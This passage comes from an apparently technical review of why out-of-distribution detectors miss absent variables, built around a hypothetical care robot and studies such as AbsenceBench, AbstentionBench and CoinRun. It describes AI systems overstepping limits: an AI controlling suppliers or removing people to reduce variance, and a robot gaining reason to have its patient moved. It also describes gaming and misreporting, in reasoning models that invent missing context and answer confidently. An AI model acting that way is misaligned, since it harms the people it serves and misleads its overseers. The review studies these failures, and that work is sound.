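| Two-sided test | 0.845 | 0.458 | 0.689 | 0.576 |
| Surprisal minus file size | 0.950 | 0.863 | 0.931 | 0.736 |

The two-sided test does well on house numbers, whose surprisal is much too low, but does worse than guessing on faces. Testing inputs in batches helps somewhat. Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary batches. But when the model had trained on celebrity faces, the surprisals of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, and no batch size could have separated them. An agent would also struggle to collect useful batches, because ten camera frames of the same room are nearly identical and their average contains little more information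 than a single frame.

Subtracting file size gives the best result in every column, but how well this correction works depends on the compression program. For a model trained on clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits was 0.997 with one program and 0.493 with another, which is no better than guessing.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same failure in genetics. They trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria and used its likelihood to detect sequences from bacteria discovered later. This achieved an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C letters in a sequence. That share varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria and captures little of the finer patterns that identify them.

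Their remedy is to train a second model on the same sequences after changing letters at random, at a rate of 10–20% in most of their experiments. This destroys the fine patterns but leaves most of the background statistics. The score is then

ln p(x) − ln p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model. If the two models capture the background equally well, it cancels, and what remains depends on the patterns. The method also works on pictures, and Serrà and colleagues list its AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 as 0.912. It does require someone to choose the rate of random changes, and Ren and colleagues chose it with the help of other OOD data, real or simulated.

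One possible explanation for why a model trained on photographs gives simple images high likelihood is inductive bias, the tendency of a type of model to learn some patterns rather than others. Li and colleagues, citing work by Kirichenko and colleagues from 2020, say that models of Glow's type mainly learn how nearby pixels correlate rather than what the picture shows. In nearly all images, a pixel resembles its neighbours. A model that has mostly learned this will give smooth pictures high likelihood, whether or not they show anything from its training set. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and proposes a similar correction.

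Kamkari and colleagues (2024) explain the result by local dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the inputs around a given point can vary. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so they can occupy an extremely thin region of a model's distribution, where density is high even if the total probability is tiny. Suppose nearly all samples come from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, but one in 10¹⁰⁰ comes from a flattened copy in which 500 of the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.01. Flattening one coordinate by a factor of 100 raises the log density by 4.6 nats, so flattening 500 raises it by about 2,300. The rarity of the flattened copy lowers it by only 230. Samples from the copy therefore have a much higher density than ordinary ones, although nobody will ever see them. This would explain how house numbers can get high likelihoods from a model that never generates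 them.

### Are the models at fault, or density itself?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attributed the problem to errors in the models in 2021. They assume that the photographs and the house numbers have separate supports, so the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero, and any higher value must be an estimation error. This assumption also removes the problem with coordinates, since a density of zero remains zero under any change of coordinates.

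Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two sets of images have separate supports. They observe that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set makes its density positive everywhere. They also think people should distrust their intuitions about overlap in thousands of dimensions, given how poor intuition is about high-dimensional Gaussians.

The noise gives house numbers a nonzero density, but that density can still be extremely low. Suppose that any photograph the distribution could produce differs from a given house number by at least 0.1 in a typical colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The mismatch then lowers the house number's log density by 3,072 × (0.1/0.01)²/2, or about 150,000 nats, so a perfect model would still rank it far below any ordinary photograph. Glow instead ranked house numbers about 2,300 nats above the photographs.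 The fault in this experiment is therefore probably in the models, unless the distribution behind CIFAR-10 includes pictures very similar to house numbers.

But density isn't a good measure of how strange an input is when the training distribution can produce that input. The white pixels, the door that never closes and the flattened Gaussian all have exactly known distributions, so a better density model wouldn't change the outcome. An agent's designers also can't tell in advance whether the training distribution can produce a given input, because a finite sample doesn't show where the support ends, and in practice trained density models give every possible input some density.

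Estimation error is not the only problem, because a model that fits its training data better can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues give a simple example. Ordinary inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model, centred on 0, flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the data very badly, but its density falls steadily as x rises, so it flags only high values. Its AUROC is about 0.92, the best any test can achieve here. It does better because its error happens to make it flag the side where the OOD inputs lie, which the designer of a real test would not know how to arrange.

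They found the same conflict in trained models. In one experiment, they fitted a cluster to each class in the internal features of an image classifier. As they replaced the measured shape of the clusters with a cruder one, the fit to ordinary data got steadily worse and detection of OOD images steadily better. In another, they trained a series of image models on celebrity faces and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs. The models with the worst fit detected the photographs poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

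Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored images by the model's loss when removing noise, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score detected photographs of plants and animals from a separate collection fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to the texture images and had the model remove it, the model often restored the images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

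## How can an input stay probable when what matters has vanished?

An input's surprisal sums over everything in it, so losing one important thing may barely change the total. Sometimes the loss doesn't change the input at all. The care robot would face both problems even if its density model matched the training distribution exactly.

### Three ways to lose a variable

The robot's utility depends on the patient taking her medicine, which requires her to be in the room. In a visible absence, the camera shows an empty bed and a flat sheet, so anyone who looked at the picture would notice that she was gone.

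An absence is hidden when the observations are the same as they would be if the missing person or object were still there. On the morning after the ambulance came, the woman's blanket lay in a heap, just as it did when she slept under it. A faulty camera that resends an old picture can also hide an absence, as can the thief in a well-known thought experiment who takes a diamond from a vault but leaves the security camera showing it. Whether an absence is hidden depends on the sensors, since a thermal camera would show that nobody was under the blanket.

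The concept behind the variable can also stop applying, which Armstrong calls model splintering. Suppose a doctor replaces the tablets with an implant that releases the drug around the clock. The camera still shows an ordinary picture of the patient in bed. But the robot's utility depends on whether she took this morning's dose, and there are no morning doses any more. A better camera wouldn't help, because nobody has decided what the robot should now count as success.

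### Adding up the surprisal

Let x be the image and v be whether the patient is in the room. If the image shows which it is, then

−ln p(x) = −ln P(v) − ln p(x|v).

The first term is the surprisal of v. The second is the surprisal, given v, of everything else in the picture, such as the folds in the blanket, the light from the window and the camera noise.

Suppose the surprisal of ordinary images follows a bell curve with a mean of 5,000 nats and a standard deviation of 50. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then flags images above about 5,082 nats. Suppose also that the patient is absent from 0.1% of training images, so her absence has a surprisal of −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. If the rest of the picture is as surprising as usual, images of the empty bed average 5,007 nats, and the test flags 6.6% of them, only slightly more than if it flagged 5% of images at random. Over 10,000 mornings like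 those in training, the test would raise about 500 alarms. The patient would be absent on about 10 of those mornings, and the test would flag fewer than one of the 10 on average.

But the rest of the picture will probably be less surprising than usual. An empty bed has less detail than an occupied one, and Serrà and colleagues found that simple images tend to get high likelihoods. If the absence removes 50 nats of detail, the average falls to 4,957 nats and the test flags only 0.6% of empty beds. The robot is less likely to stop for an empty bed than for an ordinary morning.

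The green paint has the opposite effect because it changes so much of the picture. Even if it added only one nat to each of 500 small patches of wall, the total would rise by 500 nats and the test would flag practically every image. The patient's absence alone would push an otherwise average image over the threshold only if it had a surprisal of 82 nats, a probability of around 10⁻³⁶, and hospital stays are more common than that.

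A sharper camera can make the test worse. It doesn't change how often the patient is absent, so the absence still adds 6.9 nats, but the extra pixels add variation to the rest of the picture. If the pixels varied independently, four times as many would double the standard deviation to 100 nats, and the detection rate would fall from 6.6% to 5.8%. (Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller.)

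Pooling images helps if they are independent, because the average surprisal of n images has a standard deviation of 50/√n, while the shift caused by the patient's absence stays the same. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming the patient is absent from every image in the batch. The last column is for a two-sided (typicality) test.

| Images in the batch | Absence adds 6.9 nats | Absence also removes 50 nats of detail | Same, with a two-sided test |
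|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 10 | 11% | almost 0% | 78% |
| 100 | 40% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 450 | 90% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The two-sided test does well here because the empty bed removes far more surprisal than it adds. If it removed only 6.9 nats of detail, the two changes would cancel, and average surprisal would not reveal the absence for any number of images.

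Independent images are also hard to get. At one image a morning, 450 images take about 15 months, and the patient would have missed every dose in that time. Frames taken on the same morning aren't independent, because they share the same light and the same blanket. If the surprisals of any two frames have a correlation of 0.5, then no number of frames can bring the standard deviation of their average below 35 nats or raise the detection rate in the first column above about 7.4%.

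A model of the whole history may give the absence even less weight. If hospital stays last a week on average, the first empty morning has a surprisal of about 8.9 nats, but each one after that adds only 0.15, because a patient who was away yesterday is probably still away today. Seven empty mornings then add about 10 nats in total, compared with 48 if absences were independent from day to day.

### Rarity and stakes

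The term −ln P(v) depends only on how often v takes a given value, not on whether that value causes the patient to miss a dose. If the bedside lamp is off in 0.1% of training images, an unlit lamp also adds 6.9 nats, although the patient can take her tablets without its light.

Surprisal comes from the theory of communication, which was not designed to measure importance. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1952) described the amount of information in that theory as a measure of a message's statistical rarity. They proposed a separate theory for the information a sentence carries within a given language. A robot could not use even that theory to determine which facts matter to a patient.

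Surprisal can even fall as failures become more frequent. If the patient were away one morning in ten, her absence would have a surprisal of only 2.3 nats, although the robot would make a hundred times as many useless deliveries. The robot might have learned to handle such a common situation if its training loss counted missed doses. But if the loss counted only cups on the table, those mornings could have taught the robot that delivering to an empty room is fine.

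### Singling out the part that matters

A natural remedy is to score only the part of the input that matters. Ren and colleagues start from this idea. They treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which carries the patterns specific to the training data, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S).

An image consists of a background and a semantic part, the objects. In a text, the background is very common words such as "the", and the semantic part is the words that carry its meaning. An OOD input may have the same background as the training data and differ only in the semantic part, so one proposal is to use only the probability of the semantic part, p(x_S).

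For the care robot, the semantic part would ideally be v alone. A test on −ln P(v) would flag every visibly empty bed, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. So the image contains all the information the robot needs, but variation in the rest of the picture swamps it.

But making the split isn't always easy, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because they observe only the input x. They therefore train a second model on randomly altered inputs and take the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) finds it hard to see how anyone could learn such a split in practice. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) objects that the split may not suit all image content, and that the use of random alterations lacks a principled explanation. It proposes dividing the full model's likelihood by that of a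 local model, so that the score reflects structure beyond small neighbourhoods of pixels. This might help with a patient, who is a large structure, but the score would also reflect other large structures, such as a wardrobe.

The ratio used by Ren and colleagues could even remove the evidence that the patient is missing. Changing 15% of the pixels at random leaves a sleeping patient recognisable, so the altered images also show her 99.9% of the time. If the second model learns this, both models give her absence a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and the ratio cancels it as background.

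Another option is to show the model what to look for. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* points out that many detection methods amount to a likelihood ratio with a stand-in for the unknown density of OOD inputs, and that real OOD data is a natural source for the stand-in. It describes a training rule that penalises the model by

max{0, C − ln p(x_in) + ln p(x_out)},

where x_in is an ordinary image, x_out is an outlier and C is the number of pixels. The penalty disappears only when the ordinary image's log-likelihood is higher by at least C. For an image of 1,000 pixels, that is a gap of 1,000 nats.

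If the outliers were pictures of empty beds, this rule could make the robot's density model good at detecting empty beds. The score would then reflect the designers' priorities rather than how often patients are away. But the designers would have to think of empty beds in advance, which the low-probability test was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Would a perfect density notice?

These figures hold only if the patient was sometimes absent in training. Suppose instead that the staff staged every episode with her in bed, so the training distribution could never produce an empty one. Then an empty bed has P(v) = 0 and infinite surprisal. A perfect density model would flag every visibly empty bed on the first image, at any false-alarm rate, however noisy the rest of the image was. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath used the same argument to defend density after the house-number experiments.

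This defence is correct when the absence is visible. Le Lan and Dinh's results don't refute it, because they assume the density is above zero everywhere.

A low-probability test fails for hidden absences. The patient has often slept under a heaped blanket like this one, so a perfect model gives the image of the blanket alone an ordinary density. Le Lan and Dinh write an image as x = X(ω), where ω is the actual scene and X is everything that turns it into an image, including the lighting and the lens. Their argument about coordinates concerns invertible changes to x, which lose no information about ω, but the camera is not invertible. It can turn a patient under a blanket and a blanket alone into the same image, and any score computed from that image is then the same for both, as with the lava and the rock. If mornings with a hidden absence produce the same mix of images as ordinary mornings,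 a test that uses only the current image flags both equally often, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% it detects 5% of hidden absences.

The image may even count as evidence that the patient is there. Suppose she is away on 0.1% of mornings, and staff usually make the bed when a patient leaves, so a heaped blanket is one-tenth as common when she is away. Seeing the heap should lower the robot's probability that she is away from 0.1% to about 0.01%. This reasoning is correct, but it would lead the robot to the wrong conclusion on the morning after the ambulance came.

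To do better, the robot needs another observation, which it could get by saying good morning. If the patient answers 95% of the time when she is there, silence raises the probability that she is away from 0.1% to about 2%. That may be enough to justify lifting the blanket or calling a nurse.

Even when an absence is visible, no designer has the perfect density. If 10,000 independent training images contain no absence, the designers can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/10,000. That guarantees a surprisal of only 8.1 nats, which would raise the detection rate to about 7%. An average image would need 82 nats to cross the threshold, and establishing that by counting alone would take around 10³⁶ images. If the episodes were real mornings rather than staged ones, hospital stays were possible all along and the sample missed them.

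A trained model does more than count, so it may give an empty bed a density far lower or far higher than the data justifies. The density can be too high because learned densities fill gaps. If a machine's temperature readings cluster around 5 and 25 degrees, with none in between, a single bell curve fitted to them peaks at 15 degrees, which the machine never reached. Image models are much more flexible than a bell curve, but they also extend what they have learned. A model that has learned how sheets, pillows and mattresses look around a patient could plausibly combine them into an empty bed. Designers want a model to fill gaps when the new combination is harmless, and nothing in the training images shows that an empty bed is different.

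A perfect density model would also assign zero density to green walls or a new lamp if the training distribution could never produce them. A density of zero would therefore show that the morning was unprecedented, but not whether the change mattered.

### Variables that never changed in training

If the patient was there in every training episode, the training data doesn't determine what her presence is worth, just as Armstrong's happy and sad humans don't determine what being human is worth. Let v be 1 when she is in the room and 0 when she is not, and let U(x, v) be the utility that the designers intend, where x now covers everything else that matters. Now add a term:

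U′(x, v) = U(x, v) + (1 − v) · g(x).

In training, 1 − v is always zero, so U′ equals U in every episode, whatever the function g is. In an empty room, g could make a delivery worth nothing, as much as usual, or a large negative amount. All of these functions would still fit the data equally well after another million episodes with the patient in bed.

A learning system still ends up with some utility function, and its inductive bias determines which one. A preference for simple functions probably wouldn't help, because the simplest function omits v and gives the same utility to a delivery to an empty room as to any other delivery.

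The same problem arises when two variables change only together. Suppose that in training the patient takes her tablets whenever the cup reaches the table, and never otherwise. If each success earns 1 point, the reward could be

a · (cup on the table) + b · (tablets taken), with a + b = 1.

The training data determines the sum of a and b but not the individual weights. In the empty room, the cup is on the table but nobody takes the tablets, so the delivery is worth a, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

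If the learned utility does not depend on the patient, the robot has no reason to keep her in the room. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

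Russell says "often", which allows for exceptions, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines when his warning holds. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. If the AI's goal is to make as many as possible, taking over the world is useful because it could then make vastly more. If its goal is to make only 15, an efficient factory seems to be enough, and the AI apparently has little reason to disturb anything else.

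But the world is not perfectly predictable. Give the AI the utility −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Its expected utility is then

−Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²,

where E[w] is the average of w and Var(w) is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing its job. The first term rewards it for removing every source of random variation, which could mean building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers, or removing people who might get in the way. An ordinary target can therefore still push other variables to extreme values. How far a real system would go depends on its abilities and on what else its designers constrain, and the formula doesn't settle that.

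The care robot could have the same incentive on a small scale. Suppose its designers want the cup within easy reach, so they score each visit by −d², where d is the cup's distance in centimetres from a marked spot, measured a few minutes after delivery. When the patient is there, she reaches for the cup and puts it back somewhere else. If its position along the table's edge then varies around the spot with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the average score is −25. In an empty room, nobody touches the cup and the score is 0.

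The robot therefore scores higher without her. If it can influence where she is, for instance by asking the staff to move her to another room, it has a reason to do so. Its choices could then make her absent every morning. But each image's surprisal still comes from the training distribution, where she was away 0.1% of the time, so her absence adds the same 6.9 nats as before. If the empty bed also removes 50 nats of detail, the images have lower surprisal than they did when she was there, and a low-probability test is less likely to flag them.

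## Do experiments show that missing things go unnoticed?

Experiments with factory inspection systems, language models and game-playing agents show that they often overlook missing things, but do much better once someone has specified what should be there. None of these experiments exactly reproduces the care robot's situation.

### Missing parts in a factory

Inspection software usually learns from photographs of good products only, because faulty ones are rare and varied. MVTec LOCO, a public dataset from 2022, contains 3,644 photographs of five kinds of product and distinguishes two kinds of fault. Structural anomalies are damage, such as a scratch or a stain. In logical anomalies, the parts are undamaged but wrongly arranged, for instance with one missing, misplaced or extra. One of the products is a box of pushpins with 15 compartments, each of which should hold one pin. A bent pin is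 a structural anomaly, and an empty compartment is a logical one.

Many detectors compare small patches of a photograph with patches from good products. They find a crack easily because it looks unlike anything in the training photographs. But when a pin is missing from a box of pins, the patch may show only the floor of the box, which is also visible around the pins in good products. *PUAD* (2024) reports that, on MVTec LOCO, conventional detectors are good at finding structural anomalies, such as cracks, and weak at finding logical ones, such as missing pins. The detector in *LogicAL* (2024) scored 0.936 on structural anomalies and 0.846 on logical ones. Not every detector shows this gap. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists an older detector, f-AnoGAN, with poor AUROCs on both, 0.627 for structural anomalies and 0.659 for logical ones.

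Newer detectors check whole components. CSAD and SALAD divide a photograph into parts and check the overall composition as well as the local appearance. *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) describes a detector that starts from a list of component names, marks where each component is, and trains on maps in which it has deleted, swapped or duplicated some of them. The table gives AUROCs for these three detectors and for PatchCore, which is patch-based. The first column comes from *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026), and the others come from *LogiCo*. MVTec AD is an older dataset in which nearly all the faults are damage.

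| Detector | MVTec LOCO, logical only | MVTec LOCO, both kinds | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.991 |
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.932 | 0.972 |
| LogiCo | not reported | 0.963 | 0.996 |

CSAD and SALAD are far better than PatchCore at logical anomalies but worse at the damage in MVTec AD. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports the same trade-off within a single system, which scored 0.991 on MVTec AD with its logical checks off and 0.784 with them on. LogiCo does well on both MVTec AD and MVTec LOCO. PatchCore's low scores on MVTec LOCO can't all be due to missing parts, since it does about equally badly when the test includes damage. The damage in MVTec LOCO may be harder to see than in MVTec AD.

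So software can detect a visible absence well if its designers know that parts and their arrangement matter, but harmless changes to the photograph can make it less accurate. Efe and Temizel randomly left each test photograph unchanged, darkened it by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrank it by 5, 10 or 15%. None of these changes removes a part, yet CSAD's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.681 and SALAD's from 0.964 to 0.623. At the strongest settings, both rated most of the good products as more anomalous than the median faulty product in an unaltered photograph. The green walls and the empty bed pose the same problem, because a harmless change to the whole picture outweighs the loss of one important thing.

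Most of SALAD's loss came from scores that changed with the lighting or zoom, so a separate threshold for each condition would recover much of it. CSAD mostly lost the ability to tell good products from faulty ones, even among photographs altered in the same way, so no choice of threshold would fix it.

In Efe and Temizel's own method, a person writes a short description of a correct product. A language model proposes 20 ways to violate the description, an image editor makes these violations in photographs of good products, and people check the results with the help of another model. A classifier then learns to tell the edited photographs from the originals. It scored 0.932 on unaltered photographs and 0.925 on the mixture, although its training included no darkening or shrinking. Efe and Temizel don't know exactly why its score is so stable. One possibility they give is that the classifier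 weighs evidence for a fault against evidence for a good product, having seen both under the same lighting.

The experiments didn't separately test faults outside the list of proposed violations, which are the worrying ones for an agent. The method would help the care robot if the description said that a patient should be in the bed and the patient's absence was visible, as all the absences in MVTec LOCO are.

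### Missing lines in a text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a poem, a sequence of numbers, or a proposed change to computer code, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions.

The score is F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of listed lines that really are missing. A perfect score is 100. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems but 30.9 on code, where no model exceeded 40. GPT-4o averaged 42.0.

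When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, at the same rate, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code, so document length was not the main difficulty. Models did worse at finding deletions when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an agent that has to notice a single missing item. The reason may be that scattered gaps interrupt the text more often than long ones.

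The proposed explanation concerns attention, the operation by which these models combine information from different places in a text. Each piece of text j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, both lists of numbers. To process another piece, the model forms a query q and computes

output = Σ wⱼ vⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ),

leaving out a scaling constant. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. An inserted line has keys of its own, so a query can pick it out. A deleted line leaves no key behind in the copy, so there is nothing at the gap for a query to match. The weights always add up to 1, so the model still averages over whatever else is there.

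The explanation doesn't make the task impossible, because the missing line still has keys in the original document. The model can take a line from the original and search the copy for its counterpart. But it has to do this for every line, and infer from a poor match that the counterpart doesn't exist.

To test the explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would help regardless of why the task is difficult.

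The models date from early 2025, so their scores don't show how well current models do. The task is also easier than an agent's, because the models had the complete original and knew that something was missing. The care robot has no list of what a normal morning contains, and nobody asks it what is missing. Fu and colleagues think the results may overestimate performance in realistic situations.

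### Questions with missing information

A missing premise is harder to find than a missing line, because there is no complete version to compare against. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. For example, "A pharmacist has 40 tablets and sells 15. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

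They measured how often models abstained when they should, counting replies that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to nearly zero on one of medical questions. Larger models in the Llama family abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. (Another language model judged the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences mean little.)

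Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning with versions without it. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable problems but generally made abstention worse. A carefully written instruction increased abstention.

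The cause may be similar to the robot's problem, where the patient was present in every training episode. If every practice problem has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, training includes no case where abstaining is rewarded more than guessing. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that training on automatically checkable answers reduced abstention in another family of models.

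A model may answer an unanswerable question even when the missing information has affected its internal state. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, all from 2025 or earlier, represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to turn this into an explicit refusal. A monitor that reads these internal representations could therefore have more information than the models' behaviour suggests.

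### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

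In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent earned the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to reach the end. Running right was apparently easier to learn than going for the coin.

The agents had no detector and no way to report anything unusual, so this result doesn't show a failure of OOD detection. The coin was in plain view, and the controls and obstacles had not changed. The coin's position no longer correlated with the end of the level, but the agents kept acting competently as if it did. Even a perfect detector of misplaced coins would not have changed where they ran, unless it stopped them.

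Langosco and colleagues make "competently" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent pursues some goal or that it follows a policy not optimised for anything. In a small grid world, they computed the path's surprisal under each explanation, where lower surprisal means a better fit. When the goal had moved and the agent went to the goal's old location, the surprisal was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the agent still looked goal-directed. A policy that had only memorised a route got stuck when its starting point changed, and it also missed the goal. Its surprisals were 72 and 69, so the goal explanation fit slightly worse.

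Another test by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to the case of a vanished variable. The CoinRun agents have a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Removing the coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, even though it was the only source of reward, so a monitor watching for a fall in expected reward would not have raised an alert.

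The critic didn't share the policy's mistaken goal. Its estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agents ran straight through it in all 114 cases where they reached it.

Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level. Both ways of varying the training require designers to know in advance that the coin matters and its position doesn't. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on the changed levels without receiving any reward information.

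### Drifting towards a constant output

The CoinRun levels changed very little. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that on stranger inputs, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant value. This value is close to the best output for a network that can't see its input. For a classifier, that best output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. The drift appeared in eight datasets of images and text, but not for some kinds of input, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

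Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant. Training tunes the weights to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. In trained networks, the accumulated constants are close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

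Whether this makes an agent cautious depends on which action has the best average reward when the input is ignored. Kang and colleagues tested a task with ten picture classes that pays 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A label guessed without looking at the picture is right one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. A network that predicted the reward for each option therefore abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

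For the care robot, the same drift could be harmful. Suppose a useful delivery is worth 1, a useless one is worth −4 and calling a nurse is worth 0. If deliveries were useful on 99.9% of training mornings, a blind delivery is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−4) = 0.995. A robot that drifted towards this estimate would deliver the tablets instead of calling a nurse. More generally, if an agent's usual action nearly always worked in training, its blind guess favours repeating that action.

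The drift toward a constant output might not begin in an empty room. Kang and colleagues measured how far inputs had moved from the training data by training a small network to tell the two apart. If the patient's absence were hidden, that network could do no better than chance. A constant output also wouldn't explain the CoinRun agents, which kept responding to obstacles. Kang and colleagues leave agents that take many steps to future research.

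### Probability and reward in the same test

None of these studies removes the variable that an agent's reward depends on and then measures how probable the agent's inputs are. The inspection experiments remove parts and measure whether the missing parts are noticed, but they don't involve an agent. Langosco and colleagues move or hide an agent's reward, but their main experiments don't measure how probable the resulting images are.

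CoinRun would be a convenient place to do both. Researchers could fit a density model to images from the training levels, then erase the coin from some new levels and repaint the scenery in others. An agent can't earn any reward without a coin, but new scenery might not reduce its reward at all. If trained density models behave as the surprisal calculation for the empty bed suggests, a low-probability test would flag the new scenery much more often than the missing coin. A perfect density model would flag both changes, since no training image shows the end of a level without a coin.

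## Do distance, uncertainty and prediction error do better?

Distance, uncertainty and prediction error each catch some changes that a low-probability test misses, but all three can give normal results in an empty room, so none would reliably detect that the patient has gone. Distance tests measure how unusual the network's internal features are, uncertainty tests measure how uncertain the network's answer is, and prediction-error tests measure how far events differ from a model's forecast.

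### Distance between features

A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, one list per layer. The numbers in the last layer before the output are its features, written e(x) for an input x. In a trained classifier, the features of each class usually form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the nearest cluster, relative to the cluster's spread:

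d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is a matrix recording how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, d² is the sum of their squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 5 then counts as 25 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.25 in a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

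This is still a density test, because the log density of a Gaussian falls by d²/2, but using features instead of pixels can make a large difference. Suppose the robot's network has 512 independent features, and one of them is 1 when someone is in the bed and 0 otherwise. If the patient is absent from 0.1% of training images, that feature has a variance of about 0.001, so an empty bed adds about 1,000 to d². For ordinary images, d² averages about 512, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the test flags nearly every empty bed.

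It succeeds because it overstates how surprising the absence is. It fits a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values, which gives the absence a surprisal of 500 nats when the true figure is 6.9. A bedside lamp that is off equally rarely would get the same score.

Nearest-neighbour tests make no assumption about the shape of the clusters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the general method, which stores the features of the training inputs and measures how far a new input's features are from them. A common version uses

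d_k(x) = ‖e(x) − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. The choice of k matters for the robot. If 10 of its 10,000 training images show an empty bed, a new empty bed has close matches among those 10, so a test with k = 1 accepts it. With k = 50, at least 40 of the neighbours must show the patient, so the distance is larger. It may still not be large enough, since a plain distance adds up differences in all the features and one feature can get lost among 512.

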